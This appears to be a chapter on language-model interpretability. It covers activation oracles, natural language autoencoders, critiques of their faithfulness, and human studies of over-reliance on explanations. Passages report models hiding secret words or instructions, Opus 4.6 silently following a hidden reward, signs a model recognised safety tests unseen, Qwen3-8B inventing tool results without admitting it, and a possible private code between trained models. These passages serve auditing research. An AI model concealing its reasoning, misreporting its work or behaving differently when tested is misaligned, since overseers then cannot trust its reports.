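The earliest automatic descriptions were short labels. Šekrst and Geld recount that in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of single neurons (the units of a network) in GPT-2. A neuron that is active on "Monday" and "Thursday" might get the label "days of the week". The method then scores the label by how well it predicts the neuron's activity on other text. Researchers later labelled the latents of sparse autoencoders in the same way. Feldhus and Kopf surveyed the work on such descriptions in 2025.

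Bills and colleagues pointed out that the score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something correlated with it. The latent that detected Italian subjects but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" may be an example. A label also describes one component over many texts, so it doesn't show what the whole activation contains at a particular moment.

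### Models that answer questions about activations

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The activation comes from a prompt designed to make it encode known information. For example, the prompt might be an instruction for an assistant to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's manner. A commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

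Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million more varied examples. Some were Pan's questions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activation. To pass an activation v to the oracle, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token in an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

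The scaling gives the added part the same length as h, so activations from different layers and models all arrive at a suitable size.

The oracles were tested on models trained to withhold information. In one test, the target model gives hints about a word but never states it. The oracle identified the word from the activations 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, the target model follows a hidden instruction. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind.

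To test whether an oracle can recover more from the activations than the prompt itself, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them prompts that contained only a name. The oracles correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14 per cent of the time for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open models managed about 5 per cent. The oracles were therefore reading some information that wasn't in the prompt, but not much of it, since the open target models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly. The oracles also often guessed wrongly, and had not been trained to express doubt.

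In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what internal features encode, how activations affect one another, and which input tokens influence the output, using the results of other interpretability methods as the correct answers. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and three other researchers did not find this advantage. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect one of the two models, and each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. Li's team had found an advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task, so the advantage may depend on the task.

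### The natural language autoencoder

All these methods need training examples with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use two modified copies of the target model:

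- The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token. It writes a description z, usually four or five short snippets.
- The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate R(z) of h.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

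loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Unmodified copies can't do this. The verbaliser has never processed an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. The researchers cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

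Claude is given only the passage, not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what another model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that these guesses introduce unknown biases. Training on them also teaches the verbaliser to write about a model's expectations before it is rewarded for describing an activation accurately.

The main stage uses reinforcement learning. For the open models, each step works as follows:

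1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each one.
3. Each description gets the reward −‖h − R(z)‖², which is higher the closer the estimate is.
4. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely.
5. The reconstructor's weights move a little in the direction that brings its estimates closer to h.

Nothing in this reward requires readable text. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore add a penalty, so that the verbaliser maximises

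average reward − β × KL(V, V₀)

V is the verbaliser's current distribution over next tokens, V₀ is its distribution after the supervised stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of V(t) × ln(V(t)/V₀(t)) over every possible next token t. It is zero if the verbaliser still writes as it did after the supervised stage, and grows as its style changes.

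The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with these altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R² computed over whole activations instead of single outputs. For example, suppose each activation is a vector of two numbers with length 1, and the mean activation is (0, 0). Always guessing the mean then gives a squared error of 1. If the activation is (1, 0) and the estimate is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the average squared error is also 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6.

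The supervised stage reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on tests where the researchers knew roughly what an activation should contain, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of classification questions rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The method also requires a lot of computation. Training on one open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

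### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

To test whether the descriptions relate to what the model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to a known example of planning. Claude Opus 4.6 receives the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and writes a second line that ends with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit.

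They then tested whether that activation affected the rhyme:

1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both the original and the edited text into activations.
3. They subtracted the first from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added Δ, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the model's real activation at the line break: h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.
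5. The model wrote its second line.

When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the change worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd fragments. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may be mainly at another layer or spread over several tokens.

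In another experiment, the user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of its internal activity so that even numbers were penalised instead, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is a better test than the rhyme experiment because the edit didn't introduce the output it was meant to produce. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

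### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the passage. They found several patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.
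- Most false claims were at least related to the passage.
- Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, so the researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and check any conclusion by another method. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions had referred to Russian long before the reply. The researchers therefore searched the training data and found prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

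Such claims about the text are easy to check. The patterns may not hold for claims about what the model intends or expects, because there is no passage to compare them with.

### The sufficiency objection

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. Their argument has four premises:

1. The score measures only how closely the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the text.
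2. For this, the text has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to describe what the activation does in the network.
3. A statement about what the activation does therefore earns credit only for how it shifts the estimate, and a false statement that shifts it equally well earns the same credit.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation really plays.

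A high score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims, that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, might not lower the score.

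The first premise just describes the loss, and the fourth is close to the usual definition of faithfulness. The second is easier to dispute, because what identifies an activation may also be part of its role. If the activation at the line break encodes a plan to end with "rabbit", a text can hardly identify it without mentioning rabbits. But "the poem has already mentioned a rabbit" might help the reconstructor almost as much as "the next line will end with a rabbit", even though only the latter describes a plan.

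The deletion results fit the third premise. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting related false claims harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that we should expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the activation's content, whether or not the claim is true. They also note that the number of false claims did not fall during training, although it should have if the score penalised falsehood.

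The steering experiments are the best reply to the objection. If Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme, as the description stated, then changing the plan should change the rhyme, and about half the time it did. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but argue, correctly, that the evidence comes from the model's behaviour under steering, not from the reconstruction score. The original paper doesn't treat the score as proof either, and it supports each case study with another method. The objection therefore applies to untested descriptions, which will be nearly all of them in ordinary use.

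Steering also leaves some doubt about the descriptions it does test. A direction built from the word "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" even if the original activation held no plan to do so. In the number experiment, the model may have responded to the edit as it would to an instruction that even numbers are bad, without having held a belief about rewards. Researchers could check this by editing a false claim in the same way. If that changed the behaviour just as much, a successful edit would be weak evidence that the original claim was true.

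The problem is worst for the states that researchers most want to detect. Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any of the descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were positive in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned the possibility in its own text. The share generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test. But Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely encoded artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. Researchers have no independent record of how the model interpreted the situation.

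They propose using the rhyme procedure as a routine check. An analyst edits a claim about an activation's role and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the analyst steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

### Tests on auditing tasks

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what the descriptions can be used for. Mossing also worked on the original paper. They trained their own autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and began with facts that the model may pick up from a text but can't report well: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English.

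Qwen3-8B answered questions about each fact in 32 wordings, once from the text itself and once from descriptions of its activations at a few random points in the text. With almost every wording, it was more accurate from the descriptions. The activations must therefore contain clues that the model doesn't use when asked directly. The verbaliser may have partly interpreted those clues, though, because it first learned from summaries by a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so someone with access to a strong model may not need the descriptions for questions like these.

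Another test used tasks that a broken tool made impossible. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at the invented part contained phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had not invented anything, only about 1 per cent of descriptions suggested that it had. The results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare versions of the method.

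To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which Opus 4.8 compares each description with the text and its likely continuations, rewarding specific claims that are correct and penalising those that are wrong. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague instead. For example, it described an "academic event or presentation announcement" where the earlier version had named a university and a club.

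The added supervision doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection. Opus 4.8 is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, such as those about the model's inner state. The supervision therefore doesn't directly correct the claims about intentions and expectations that an auditor would most like to rely on.

Longer training also made some results worse. Every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the technique used to answer a mathematical problem, while other abilities, such as revealing a secret word, kept improving for most of the 500 steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information that helps an auditor but contributes little to reconstruction with information that contributes more. This is some of the best evidence for the objection, because the text became less useful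 in these respects even as the reconstruction score continued to improve.

The descriptions carry information about the particular activation they describe. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the published autoencoders for four open models on activations that no text had produced. They took the activation for one word, subtracted that of a second and added that of a third, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The description named the expected word, here "queen", in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbaliser can't have copied "queen" from a prompt, so the result shows that it can identify what an activation contains, but Šekrst and Geld don't deny this.

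### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Would this change your answer?* tests whether readings of activations help explain why a model did something, which is what people usually ask. One example uses a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B, an open model, misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the researchers renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the main cause.

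The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, each stating that a certain edit to the prompt would change how often the model did something. They knew which claims were true because they had run the edits. A strong language model judged each claim either from the transcript alone or with a tool that reads activations. The table gives each judge's AUC for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance.

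| Available to the judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the judges, and two of the tools made Gemini perform considerably worse. Changing the number of tokens or the number of questions per claim made no difference, and the results for Qwen3-8B were similar. The result is more convincing because the researchers helped develop two of the three tools.

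They also looked at why the natural language autoencoder didn't help. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely a connection between them. Of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, only three came with a description that stated the cause. Without such a statement, Opus 4.8 tended to conclude that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that didn't.

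In one case, Gemma was looking up information about a streaming channel and chose the name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, which is a reasonable association because xQc is one, but it misled the judge about where the name had come from.

The researchers also question how much the original case studies depended on the descriptions. They gave two older Claude models a plain account of four of the behaviours, such as the reply in Russian to an English message, and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the cause the descriptions had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time.

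The test puts the tools at a disadvantage because the cause is always in the prompt, where the judge can already see it. The tools did help in the experiments with secret words, where the important information was missing from the text. The judges also couldn't steer the model, and steering provided the evidence in the rhyme experiment. It is harder to tell whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, since the cause may not be visible in the prompt and no simple edit reveals the right answer.

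## What people understand and decide with each kind of explanation

The judges in those tests were language models, but most explanations are meant for people. Experiments with people measure four different outcomes:

- whether people like the explanation, which researchers usually learn from ratings;
- whether they can predict the model's output for other inputs;
- whether they can catch its errors, by accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones;
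- whether they make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Sun uses "utility" for whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

The most direct way to test an explanation's usefulness is to try it in the setting where people will use it. Madsen and colleagues give the example of measuring survival rates in a hospital, and say that such a test should include explanations by humans for comparison. Researchers who work on text models rarely run these tests because they take so long. Most experiments use a simpler task and an online panel.

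### How trust can rise while decisions get worse

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from a model. As an invented example, suppose a model advises doctors on 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. The doctors decide correctly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
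| Right advice accepted (out of 70) | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 30) | 10 | 22 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 72 |

The explanations make the doctors more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. They would look successful in a survey of trust, even though the doctors gain four correct decisions but lose twelve.

The outcome also depends on how often the model is right. If it were right about 95 patients and the doctors accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from about 85 to 88. If the model were right 87.5 per cent of the time, explanations would not change the number of correct decisions. An experiment with many wrong predictions can therefore make an explanation look more harmful than it would be with a better model.

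### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a network. One network rated film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 students, some of whom took part twice. They saw one of five types of explanation:

- LIME, the local linear surrogate;
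- Anchor, which finds a rule, such as the presence of a word, that makes the prediction very likely to stay the same;
- a prototype, which is the stored example most similar to the input, from a network that classifies by such examples;
- a decision boundary, which is a series of small edits that changes the prediction;
- a combination of all four.

In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the other test, they predicted the network's output for an altered version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The network was wrong as often as it was right, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

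The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
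| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are 8 to 13 points. Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes on altered inputs. About one in 20 would pass that threshold by chance, so these two need confirmation. The experiment was too small to show that the other explanations don't work, but it does show that they don't all help a lot.

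In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor explained the prediction with a rule based on the word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied, and students could not infer from it that the prediction would become negative. Across all explanation types, only 7 of 13 responses were right.

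The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they did not clearly improve the students' own predictions of the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the output better with explanations they rated higher.

Concepts are easier to recognise than weights, but people can only keep track of a limited number. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes an experiment with 125 people recruited online. They looked at a photo of a scene and ticked the concepts they saw from a list. A program then used a weighted sum of their ticks to score four possible classes. After seeing the scores, they chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

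| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per photo | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | none listed | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class with the highest score was the model's prediction. The researchers chose photos for which ticking the concepts correctly would always lead to the right class, so the errors came from people missing or misjudging concepts. Longer lists took more time without improving the result, and people shown example images did almost as well in less time.

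The researchers recommend fewer than 32 concepts, partly because 82 per cent of people, when asked, preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent preferred 64. Nobody did the recognition task with 64. The bird classifier with a concept bottleneck has 112 attributes, far more than most people would want. The classifier scores the concepts itself, so a reader has less to do than in this experiment, but anyone who wants to correct a score must first recognise that it is wrong.

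### Heatmaps and similar images

Catching errors differs from predicting a model's output, because people can use their own knowledge of the answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photos, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some groups also saw a saliency map (also called a heatmap). Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The classifier had labeled a third of the photos correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial photos, which had been deliberately changed in tiny ways that made the classifier fail.

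| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photos | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people similar images worked best for everyday photos. In one case, the classifier had called a bee-eater a lorikeet, and the three real lorikeets shown for comparison had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photo lacked. A heatmap would mark the bird whether the label was right or wrong.

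For dogs, the similar images did harm, because the wrong breed often looked almost the same as the right one and most people couldn't tell them apart. But when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photos and weighted the rest by how often such cases normally occur, similar images gave the best result for dogs too. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the mix of cases.

The heatmap made without the classifier came from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photo. It can't explain the classifier's decision, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. If heatmaps helped in this task, it may be because they directed attention to the object. The similar images also don't fully explain the decision, because the researchers chose them by comparing activations, not by measuring how much each image influenced the decision.

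Eleven machine-learning researchers did the same task with everyday photos. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. Heatmaps were evidently not much more useful to people experienced with them, though the groups were tiny.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores that researchers use to rank heatmaps by how well they cover the labelled object. None of the scores had a correlation above 0.22 with people's accuracy.

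### Chest X-rays with text, heatmaps or both

Unlike these experiments, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included written explanations and compared them directly with heatmaps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the model's advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with text, and advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said it was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

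The participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier gave all the advice. The researchers selected the cases so that its advice was right 70 per cent of the time. A network trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text explanations after the classifier had chosen the finding. Three expert radiologists decided whether the advice was right and rated how factually correct each explanation was.

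The four conditions led to about the same average accuracy, but results differed greatly between cases, because an explanation can contain correct facts and still support a wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four situations and illustrate each with a case.

| Advice | Facts in the explanation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Poor | Collapsed lung tissue | The explanation helped participants notice the error |
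| Right | Poor | Inhaled food or liquid | Participants did worse than without an explanation |
| Wrong | Good | Bleeding in the lung | The explanation led participants to accept the error |
| Right | Good | Pneumonia | Participants did well, especially with text |

Text explanations made participants more likely to accept advice in general. They agreed with the model 67.3 per cent of the time when its advice came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps alone and 7.3 points lower than with text and heatmaps together. When the advice was wrong but the facts in the text were good, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they had no explanation.

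The same readiness to follow advice helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Participants given text were then 6.6 points more accurate than those given heatmaps, because fewer of them rejected the advice over the bad explanation.

The combination of text and heatmap did best when right advice came with good facts and wrong advice came with poor facts. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. This gain remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but some other effects did not.

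Participants' preferences didn't match their performance. On average they ranked text first, then the combination, then no explanation, and heatmaps last. They also estimated that the same model was 17 per cent less accurate with heatmaps than with text. They took longer with text (42.8 seconds per case) than with heatmaps (39.6).

The radiologists rated whether the explanations were medically correct, not whether they were faithful to the classifier, so the experiment can't show whether faithful explanations would have misled fewer people, though they might have. For example, if a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from a mark on the film instead of the lungs, a faithful explanation would mention the mark, and a doctor would know to ignore the advice. The text generator in this experiment was trained on radiologists' reports, so it would probably write about the lungs instead.

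Other clinical results are also mixed. Kayser and colleagues cite two studies, neither of which tested text explanations. In a study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2023), visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not specialists in the task. In one by Jennifer Tang and colleagues (2023), maps showing the location of suspected lung nodules did not improve detection. The participants in *Fool Me Once?* worked online in a single session, so it is unclear whether doctors would learn over months when to distrust a fluent explanation.

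### Convincing explanations of false claims

Text can mislead even more when people know little about the subject. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, such as that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, both, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

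Without help, people judged 59 per cent of claims correctly. With passages they judged 73 per cent correctly, and with explanations 74 per cent. They took two and a half minutes per claim with passages and one minute with explanations, so explanations seem the better choice on these figures. The table shows accuracy separately for claims where the single explanation's verdict was right and claims where it was wrong.

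| Available to the reader | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

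ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better, on average, by copying every verdict. This is a poor result for explanations that were meant to help people check those verdicts.

Whether explanations or passages help people more depends on the model's accuracy, as in the invented example. If people kept accepting right and wrong explanations at these rates, both would lead to equal accuracy when about 70 per cent of the explanations were right. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so explanations would probably have a larger advantage on average today. But this assumes that people accept wrong explanations no more often than before, and a better model may write more convincing explanations for its remaining mistakes.

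### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance. Accuracy on claims with a wrong explanation rose from 35 to 56 per cent, but accuracy on claims with a correct one fell from 87 to 73 per cent, because readers could no longer just adopt the verdict. ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for a false claim. One claim was correct except that it ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for wins instead of fifth. Some readers believed the supporting argument, which repeated the error, even though the opposing argument gave the correct rank. Overall, people did no better with the two arguments than with the passages.

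When people saw the passages as well as the explanation, their accuracy on claims with a wrong explanation was 43 per cent, compared with 35 per cent with the explanation alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's introduction lists this combination among the methods that significantly reduce over-reliance, but the detailed results don't support that. People took slightly longer than with the passages alone, so they seem to have read both.

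Links to sources look more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. The experiment included every combination of right or wrong answers, with or without supporting details, and with or without clickable sources.

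Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. With either addition, people were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. That is worrying when the answer is wrong, because asking a follow-up question is one of the easiest ways to discover the mistake.

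People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had a consistent explanation or none. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that when readers rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that showed it was true. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could highlight contradictions for users. But they didn't plan the contradictions in their own study, which happened to appear in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so other features of those three questions may account for part of the effect.

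Other researchers have tried telling users how uncertain a language model is, by marking doubtful passages or adding phrases such as "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues report that some of these methods improved how users relied on the model and others did not.

### Easy reading and the comparisons still missing

These experiments support the premise that people can read sentences without training, but only in a narrow sense. Hase and Bansal's explanations involved conditional probabilities, so they had to recruit students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they still excluded two who failed a test of understanding. Si and colleagues did not need this requirement for ChatGPT's explanations, and their readers finished quickly. In the bank-loan test of stories written from SHAP scores, prose also helped people pick out the main reasons.

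People can understand an explanation without being able to judge whether it is right. The clinicians and fact-checkers understood the sentences they read and still followed them to the wrong answer. A heatmap on the wrong part of a lung can look odd to a doctor, but a sentence about that part may sound like an ordinary report. This evidence suggests that explanations that are easy to read help when the model is usually right or the reader has another way to check, and are dangerous otherwise.

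It is less certain that fluency itself causes the harm. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust text because it is assertive or sounds human, but they didn't vary either quality while keeping the facts the same. Text also contains more specific information than a heatmap, so people may reasonably give it more weight. An experiment could separate these causes by presenting the same facts as fluent prose, clumsy prose and a list.

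None of the experiments described here compares all five kinds of explanation on one task. They compare written explanations with heatmaps, charts of scores, source passages and answers alone, but not with training examples, concept scores or a small decision tree. The similar images in the study by Nguyen and colleagues come closest to an explanation by training data, but no participants in any of the experiments saw the training examples with the greatest measured influence on a prediction.

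The comparisons also leave out faithfulness. To find out whether faithful explanations help people, researchers would need a model whose workings they know, such as the four-rule review scorer. They could give one group true sentences about the model and another group false sentences that sound equally good, then ask both groups to predict its scores and catch its mistakes. A third group could work with the rules as a decision tree.
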